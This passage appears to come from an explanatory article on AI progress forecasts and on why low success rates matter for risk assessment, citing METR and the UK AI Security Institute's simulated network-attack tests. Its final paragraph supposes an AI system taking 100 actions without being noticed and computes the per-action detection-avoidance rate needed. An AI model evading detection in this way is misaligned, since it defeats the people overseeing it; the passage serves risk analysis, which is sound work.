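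In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Unlike the earlier forecasts, this one was based mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

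The main uncertainty is how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Naam cites work by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress may depend more on how long companies can keep raising their spending than on AI improving itself. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

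### When a low success rate is already enough

Someone assessing risks has to consider what AI could do for a person who can tolerate failure. If that person needs only one success, and failing has almost no consequences beyond the cost of the attempt, the break-even success rate is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success. When a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, the break-even rate is about one in 1,000.

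In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how often AI could complete a simulated attack on a computer network. It recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts and, in a later test, 6 in 10. An office that needed dependable results would find both rates too low. But if attempts are independent, a 30% success rate means a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. Raising the rate to 60% increases that chance by less than three percentage points.

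Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate rose. If the rate had stayed the same, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. The first result is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. This uncertainty matters less to a risk assessor than to a business, because even at a 7% success rate an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 42 attempts.

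Showing that AI can't do something is harder than showing that it can. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of 26%. An assessor who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs many more runs than one who wants to demonstrate it.

Rein told Filan that METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the catastrophic risks it worries about most depend on those abilities. A 50% horizon is more useful for assessing those risks than for helping a firm choose an agent.

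AI research can also benefit from agents that usually fail. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used for its expenditure horizon, told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If an agent's ideas are cheap to test, it could speed up the work even if only one in twenty is good.

In some dangerous scenarios, though, a single failure can rule out another attempt, as it may when it sets off an alarm. An AI system that had to take 100 actions without anyone noticing would need a 99.3% chance of avoiding detection on each action to have a 50% chance of completing them all undetected.
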